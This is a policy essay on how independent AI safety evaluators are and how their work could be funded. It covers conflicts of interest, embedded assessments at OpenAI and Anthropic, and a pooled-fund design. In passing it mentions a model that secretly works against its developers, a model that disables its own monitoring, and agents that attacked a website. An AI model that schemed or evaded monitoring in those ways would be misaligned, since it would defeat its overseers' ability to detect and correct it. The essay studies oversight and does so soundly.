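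METR accepts a great deal of free use of AI companies' models. This access is worth money because developers charge by the token, a small piece of text. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits the organization to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Under the policy, staff should imagine publishing full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

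### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
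| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed, says companies pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording could cover a paid consultant, a six-week visit or a permanent team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that OpenAI may have met this pledge and praises its choice of assessors, but argues that the company has not kept Altman's stronger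 promise.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refuses.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model, even if it finds that the model deceives people. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee.

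Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees. She said these conversations help evaluators find their "blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI can limit what assessors learn from its staff. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that a monitoring system failed for a week. If the engineer is not on an approved list, the assessor must inform OpenAI before discussing the failure with the engineer in any depth. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These rules keep rumours out of the reports, but engineers may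 not speak up if they know OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how its conditions limited its work, and it calls this right essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list.

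In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

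### Government institutes

Governments also run their own evaluators. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American counterpart. The American sum is about a seventh of the funding commitments METR raised in half of 2026, though both government figures were initial funding and are a poor guide to current spending.

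An institute funded by taxpayers doesn't need an AI company's fees, but both bodies have relied on companies' cooperation to test models before release. Governments also have other interests in the industry. The British government signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, hoping to use their products in public services and attract investment. An official who embarrassed either company might annoy another part of the government.

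### The case against donor-funded evaluators

Two critics argue that evaluators such as METR are much less independent than their funding rules suggest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. The head of Guidelight, an evaluation group, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

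Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably be suspicious. The comparison is a good argument about public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main concern, but it isn't evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for several reasons. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

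Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and thinks only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluations. That guess may be too low, since METR's website names 27 technical staff, but METR is still small compared with Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. Six evaluators could follow a few important decisions closely but could not monitor the whole company.

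The most serious claim concerns donors who own part of Anthropic. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round confirms some of it. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR lists both that fund's recommendations and Schmidt Sciences among its sources of support. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

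Court filings from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's bankruptcy also named Jane Street as a buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. But METR's donors are individuals from Jane Street, and the filings don't show what most of them own.

These records show that several donors, or people close to them, invested in Anthropic, but not how much each still holds. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. A donor who has done that no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises, and some of that money may go to evaluators.

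METR's link to Coefficient Giving is harder to establish. Coefficient's predecessor funded the research centre that METR split from in 2023. METR's incomplete list of donors does not name Coefficient. Gyges says METR's latest funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient had funded. That would be about a seventh of the $71 million, if it was included in that total. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

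Other evaluators receive Coefficient's money openly. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a grant of $22.7 million from it in October 2026.

### Whether donors' shares would change a report

A donor who cared only about Anthropic's share price would not need to fund an evaluator, and METR's reports have caused Anthropic trouble. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research increased concern about AI systems that build their successors, and some people have called for new regulation.

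Gyges answers that a weak evaluator may be worth having if it persuades governments that they needn't send a strong one. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors has that effect. Bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published METR's terms, which include an enforceable contract. Anthropic still emphasises that it admits evaluators voluntarily, and it could decline to renew the arrangement.

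METR responds to concerns about its funding mainly by pointing to its rules. It says that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI companies pay for METR's conclusions, but it doesn't address the complaint about donors' investments, since a ban on gifts from company employees doesn't cover shareholders.

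METR was unusually frank about a different pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It says that it set a relatively high bar for contesting companies' redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Any careful author would drop a claim that was weak and beside the point, but comparisons would have helped a reader choosing between two companies' models. No company had paid METR, so its restraint probably came from wanting to keep good relations with companies.

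### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. In an open letter, the forum set out conditions for embedded evaluation and said companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". When Bak-Coleman questioned whether the forum's own members were that independent, people involved pointed to AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations.

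Under the AEF-1 standard, the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, such as shares that staff or their spouses own. Transluce plans to use the standard to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

In a second essay, Bak-Coleman identifies several gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left or hope to get. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

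Two of Bak-Coleman's examples involve METR. In the first, a person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman links to the assessment's own disclosures as evidence, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not require it. In the second, the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention the earlier job.

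A longer list of questions would fix both problems. Excluding everyone with recent industry experience would be harder, because many of the people who understand how companies train the largest models learned by doing that work. Evaluators from outside the industry might be independent but miss most of the problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

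AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds those shares, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

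### Who controls the models and the computing

An evaluator can design its own test, take no fee and still depend on the developer to run it. Suppose METR wants to know whether a model ever disables its own monitoring, and the model actually does so once in every 10,000 long tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

With 30,000 tasks, METR would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the behaviour. If the developer supplied only enough computing for 3,000, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and METR would probably report that it had seen nothing. Even with an honest report and a well-designed test, the developer would have largely determined the result by limiting the computing.

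OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, supplies its equipment and decides whether to grant it further access. METR's donors could fund more tests of released models, but they couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or its training records.

OpenAI's agreement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom. METR can choose what to look for in the training run and change its methods as it goes. But the first assessment focuses on that one run, so it would probably miss faults that appear only in other runs.

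Epoch AI was similarly unable to repeat OpenAI's record score on FrontierMath, although it had built the test.

### Four kinds of independence

People who argue about whether an evaluator is independent often mean different things by the word. An evaluator is financially independent if an unwelcome report would not reduce its income. It has independence of access if it can see what it needs without the company choosing the evidence, and independence of publication if it can tell the public what it found. Independence of outlook is the hardest to judge, and depends on whether the evaluator would ask questions that the company's own safety staff would not think of or would prefer to avoid.

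The table rates each arrangement from its published terms and known ties.

| Arrangement | Money | Access | Publication | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Medium |
| METR at Anthropic | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| SecureBio's first review for Anthropic | Unknown | Medium | Low | Unknown |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unknown | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium |
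| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Low to medium | Low |
| METR at OpenAI | Medium to high | Medium | Unknown | Low to medium |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Medium to high | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Low to medium | Unknown | Medium |

METR and Transluce miss the top rating for money because they accept free computing. METR's donors' investments also count against it. Transluce scores lower than METR on publication because it cannot say anything about OpenAI's internal-only models. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, which gives it expertise but also makes it more of a colleague to OpenAI. Goodfire rates low for outlook because its main role is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

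Accenture rates higher on independence of outlook than on financial independence because it comes from outside the small community of AI safety researchers. Its staff have seen how clients such as banks and public agencies use AI, and they might notice ordinary failures that METR would overlook. Its outlook rating is only medium because its staff are also preparing to sell Claude to those clients.

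The complaints about METR's donors and its outlook suggest somewhat different biases. A donor with Anthropic shares would benefit from a reassuring report. But METR's mission is based on the belief that humanity could lose control of AI, so its staff have reason to take alarming evidence seriously. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank" and would presumably want evaluators to spend more time on other harms. An evaluator could be strict about the risk of catastrophe and still give those harms little attention, as SafeBench's winners did without any company's money.

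Better access may also make evaluators less independent in their outlook. The six METR employees at Anthropic will learn things no outsider could, but they will learn them from people they eat lunch with and may come to like. Rotating them every few months would limit those friendships, although each new team would have to spend part of its time learning how the company works.

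## Ways to pay for safety evaluations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadline follows from the voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that they signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company will hire its own auditor. Donors, governments or a common fund could pay instead, and each arrangement has advantages the others lack.

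### The developer chooses and pays

A developer can hire an evaluator without waiting for a new law or institution. The company whose product creates the risk then pays for the evaluation. Companies may also share more with an evaluator they trust than with one appointed by someone else.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version of this arrangement in which licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), check AI systems against set criteria. The government decides what counts as safe, IVOs compete for business, and developers opt in to gain a trusted mark and a clearer legal position. Competition could reward evaluators who find better methods, which is valuable because nobody yet knows the best way to test these systems.

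Having companies pay for their own evaluations could also reward lenient evaluators, as the history of credit ratings suggests. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord. Her question needs an answer, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

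Several safeguards would make direct payment less risky. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, that auditing firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job with a company they assessed or one of its competitors.

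Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five AI developers could not meet either limit, because one of them would have to supply 20 per cent or more. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an evaluator would need other customers or a looser rule.

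They do not think such safeguards are enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still want repeat business. They called for progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors. The six companies will instead hire their own auditors at the end of that year.

### Donors and governments

An evaluator funded by donations can publish an unwelcome report without losing a fee, and can study dangers that no company would pay anyone to study. METR relies largely on donations, although some of its supporters have ties to investors in Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie object mainly that donations are unpredictable and too small to support evaluators on the scale that AI now requires. Donors also cannot make a company give an evaluator access.

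Governments can require businesses to accept inspectors that the businesses did not choose. According to Charnock and colleagues, US regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a permanent presence inside banks with assets of more than $500 billion. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. Governments can also attract people who understand AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

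A government could pay private evaluators instead of employing its own. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, favoured more federal support for independent auditing in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). Some of the people it consulted had warned that companies can capture the auditors they hire.

The main danger of government testing is political control. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that somebody recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Two months earlier, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered a lawsuit over how little the government discloses about its tests of leading models. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result. But a president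 who wants American companies to beat China's, or is quarrelling with one of them, could have a reason to try, and secret tests would make this hard to detect.

### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund collects money from many companies and uses it to pay evaluators, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Its economic argument for charging the companies is that people who run a risky business know the most about its risks but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. The fund would work in six steps.

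1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an outside check, and make companies pay for it. A separate standards body writes the criteria.
2. A designation and oversight body licenses IVOs for particular kinds of work. An IVO that may test AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a model's hacking ability. The oversight body later inspects samples of each IVO's work and can withdraw its licence.
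3. A fund administrator collects fees from the companies in advance. The fees follow a sliding scale and reflect how much work a company's systems are likely to need. A public body approves the fees and the budget.
4. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the information they need. The administrator's allocation committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices. If several IVOs qualify, it chooses by rotation or competition.
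5. The administrator pays the chosen IVO as it completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report. It pays nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.
6. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a statement of the result and its limits. Regulators, courts and buyers then decide what to do about it.

The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick the replacement. An arbitration authority settles disputes about access. If the company disputes a finding, other IVOs can re-examine it. A protected reserve pays them so that nobody involved in the original evaluation can block the work.

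These bodies are separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If the oversight body carried out evaluations, it would have to inspect its own work. If it awarded contracts, it might hesitate to withdraw the licence of an IVO it had just hired for an important job. The administrator awards the contracts but never sees the findings, so it can't reward IVOs for agreeable ones. Neither companies nor IVOs help to govern the administrator.

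The separation is weakest between the administrator and the oversight body. Kalkar and colleagues put the administrator inside the oversight body for efficiency, but give the administrator its own governance. The oversight body's quality reviews also help determine which IVOs win future work. An IVO in a dispute with its inspectors could therefore lose income long before it lost its licence.

The four researchers' design has no bonus for accuracy like the one in the Gujarat experiment. It relies on inspections and on the prospect of more work for IVOs that do well in them. This may be sensible while evaluators still disagree about methods. All four researchers belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, a field that would grow under a compulsory fund.

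### Existing models

Kalkar and colleagues based this design on institutions in other industries. The table covers five of them, including the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

| Institution | Who pays | What protects its judgement | What it leaves to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The US securities regulator oversees its budget; companies that don't pay face legal action | They still hire their own auditors |
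| US drug review | Drug companies, by a law of 1992 | Government staff decide whether a drug is safe | They still run most of the trials |
| Health Effects Institute | The US environmental agency and vehicle makers, jointly | Separate research and review committees, independent of the sponsors | The institute does research and approves no products |
| UK "skilled person" review | The financial firm under review | The regulator can order the review and appoint the reviewer | Sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer |
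| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early | Meta decides whether to top up the trust |

A fund that assigns and pays the evaluator would go further than either the PCAOB or drug-review fees. The PCAOB's fees pay for supervising auditors, but each company still chooses and pays the firm that audits it. Drug-review fees similarly pay officials to examine evidence that the manufacturer has usually produced itself.

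The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a closer model for AI safety evaluations. It takes money from vehicle makers, who have a stake in the results, but keeps them away from the people who judge the research. The other funder is a government agency, which probably helps because the vehicle makers cannot close the institute just by ending their funding.

Meta's trust shows how far a company can bind itself voluntarily. Meta put $130 million into the trust to cover six years of the board's work, which is hearing appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta can't take the money back, but the board will eventually need more. An AI developer could set up a similar trust for its evaluators without any new law. With six years of funding, the evaluators could publish many unfavorable results before they had to ask for more money.

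### Voluntary and compulsory funds

Two earlier proposals would also put a neutral body between developers and evaluators, but neither makes companies pay.

| Proposal | Source of money | Who assigns evaluators | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Fees from companies that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Voluntary contributions from AI companies, plus donations | The fund | An independent non-profit |
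| Kalkar and colleagues | Compulsory fees | The fund administrator's committee | An administrator with its own governance |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the clearinghouse accredit auditors as well as match them with companies. Combining those jobs would be simpler than building Kalkar and colleagues' separate bodies, but it would give one federal office control over both an auditor's licence and its income. This is a serious drawback because, according to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body could do the licensing, as one does for American engineering degrees.

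Koivula and Tlaie suggest that a developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million a year, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. They wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to bring the fund's founders together and an independent non-profit to run the fund. Their precedent was the AI Safety Fund, but the Forum has since taken over running it from the Meridian Institute. To prepare for such a change, a voluntary fund needs a rule about who takes over when its independent manager leaves.

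A voluntary scheme appeals to lawmakers who dislike new taxes, and it could start sooner than a mandatory one. However, it lets the company with the most to hide stay out. Public pressure might persuade well-known developers to join, but probably not a small, little-known one.

Insurers could also pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer that underestimates a risk will lose money on claims. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Faults in a popular AI model are much harder to insure against than boiler explosions, because one fault could harm thousands of customers at once, while an explosion usually destroys one building. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and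 recommended research without endorsing any of them.

### A levy on five companies

Suppose a law charges five developers 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on AI:

| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Levy | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $80 billion | $40 million | 40% |
| Elm | $60 billion | $30 million | 30% |
| Fir | $40 billion | $20 million | 20% |
| Oak | $15 billion | $7.5 million | 7.5% |
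| Yew | $5 billion | $2.5 million | 2.5% |

The fund receives $100 million a year. It spends $60 million on two evaluations for every developer, at $6 million per evaluation, and the other $40 million on the reserve, training, public reports and administration. Yew pays $2.5 million for evaluations worth $12 million. Ash pays $40 million for the same number of evaluations and will probably object to paying more.

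Six IVOs hold the right licence, and one of them is lenient. If Ash could choose, it would pick the lenient one every time. Under a random draw, it has one chance in six of getting that IVO for any one evaluation. Ash can improve those odds without breaking a rule. It offers well-paid consulting work to three of the strict IVOs, which then have a conflict of interest and can no longer evaluate Ash. Only three IVOs remain in the draw. Here is Ash's chance of getting the lenient IVO at least once in its two evaluations, before and after:

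$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^2 \approx 31\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

Kalkar and colleagues would forbid an IVO to sell advice to the companies it evaluates, but Ash could then disqualify a strict IVO by hiring it as a consultant. To prevent this, the oversight body would have to forbid licensed IVOs to take consulting work from any developer that pays into the fund.

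Ash also keeps other kinds of influence. It decides how quickly to answer the evaluator's questions and which engineers the evaluator can meet. It can comment on the technical requirements before IVOs bid. It can offer the evaluator's best researcher a good job the following year, unless a cooling-off rule prevents this. It can also publish its own flattering test results on the day the official report appears.

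Ash's size would give it particular power over a voluntary fund. If it left, the fund's income would fall to $60 million. Evaluating the other four developers would cost $48 million, leaving $12 million for work that used to cost $40 million. Ash might get narrower tests just by asking, because the manager would know what its departure would do to the budget. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of departure, and collecting fees in advance would protect the fund if Ash had a bad year.

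A levy would not stop Ash from lobbying the lawmakers who decide what evaluators look for. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only on evidence of an imminent catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that such thresholds exclude more common harms and let developers set the agenda. Even if the fund paid for excellent evaluators, they might never test for bias under such a rule.

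### What the law says about payment and choice

None of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe creates a pooled fund. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to be evaluated, so a developer that wants an evaluation will presumably choose and pay the IVO itself. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

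Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large developers of leading models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Under this wording, the developer chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. The law also requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies. The audit fee is itself a financial tie, so someone will have to decide what share of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

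Connecticut is piloting a scheme with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), in which a company that passes gets some help with its evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for a lenient examiner. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

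*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that Congress was discussing in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
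| MONITOR Act | IVOs | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; most measures start after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues do not mention who would choose or pay the IVOs under the first two bills. This matters because a law could license IVOs carefully, require every developer to use one, and still let developers choose the most lenient one. The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using public employees, but this risks political control.

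### Experts, speed and access

Random assignment works only if there are enough competent evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred people working full-time on the safety of leading models.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that companies' demand for outside checks is still weak and that investors hesitate to back evaluators. A compulsory levy would give evaluators steady funding and guaranteed customers, and Kalkar and colleagues reserve part of the fund for training and newcomers. Because training takes time, developers' former employees could meanwhile do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Until there are more evaluators, a fund might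 do better to test a few important systems well than to send understaffed teams everywhere.

The pooled fund could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. If the fund spent a month collecting bids and another choosing among them, a developer could release its next model before the evaluation of the current one began. At that pace, a developer would have released nine models by the time most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

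The fund could save time by assigning an evaluator to a company for a year or more, instead of holding a competition for every model. This would fit Charnock and colleagues' recommendation of continuous assessments with a public report at least every quarter. The fund would still have to rotate evaluators so that they did not grow too close to the company. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions expire once the system changes in an important way, which would at least prevent a company from advertising an outdated result for a new model.

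Better funding does not help with questions that nobody knows how to test. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to disclose when they have no reliable method, and would phase in requirements as methods improve. Otherwise, a law could push evaluators to complete checklists that look thorough but measure very little.

Access is the hardest problem for any arrangement that relies on money alone. When state auditors in Michigan tried to examine software that the unemployment agency used, the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to give the auditors complete and credible data in time. The auditors did not need the developer's fees, but they still couldn't do their job properly. An AI evaluator paid by a neutral fund could have the same problem.

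For some forms of access, evaluators need legal protection more than money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports safe harbours, which are rules that protect outside evaluators from legal reprisals for honest research. These rules would help people who test models already on sale, but would not give anyone access to a developer's offices.

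For unreleased models, Kalkar and colleagues would let the arbitration authority make the final decision on what a company must hand over. If information is still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Either finding would have the most effect under a law like the MONITOR Act, where the regulator could withhold approval until the company cooperated. Under the voluntary accord, the company could release the model anyway.
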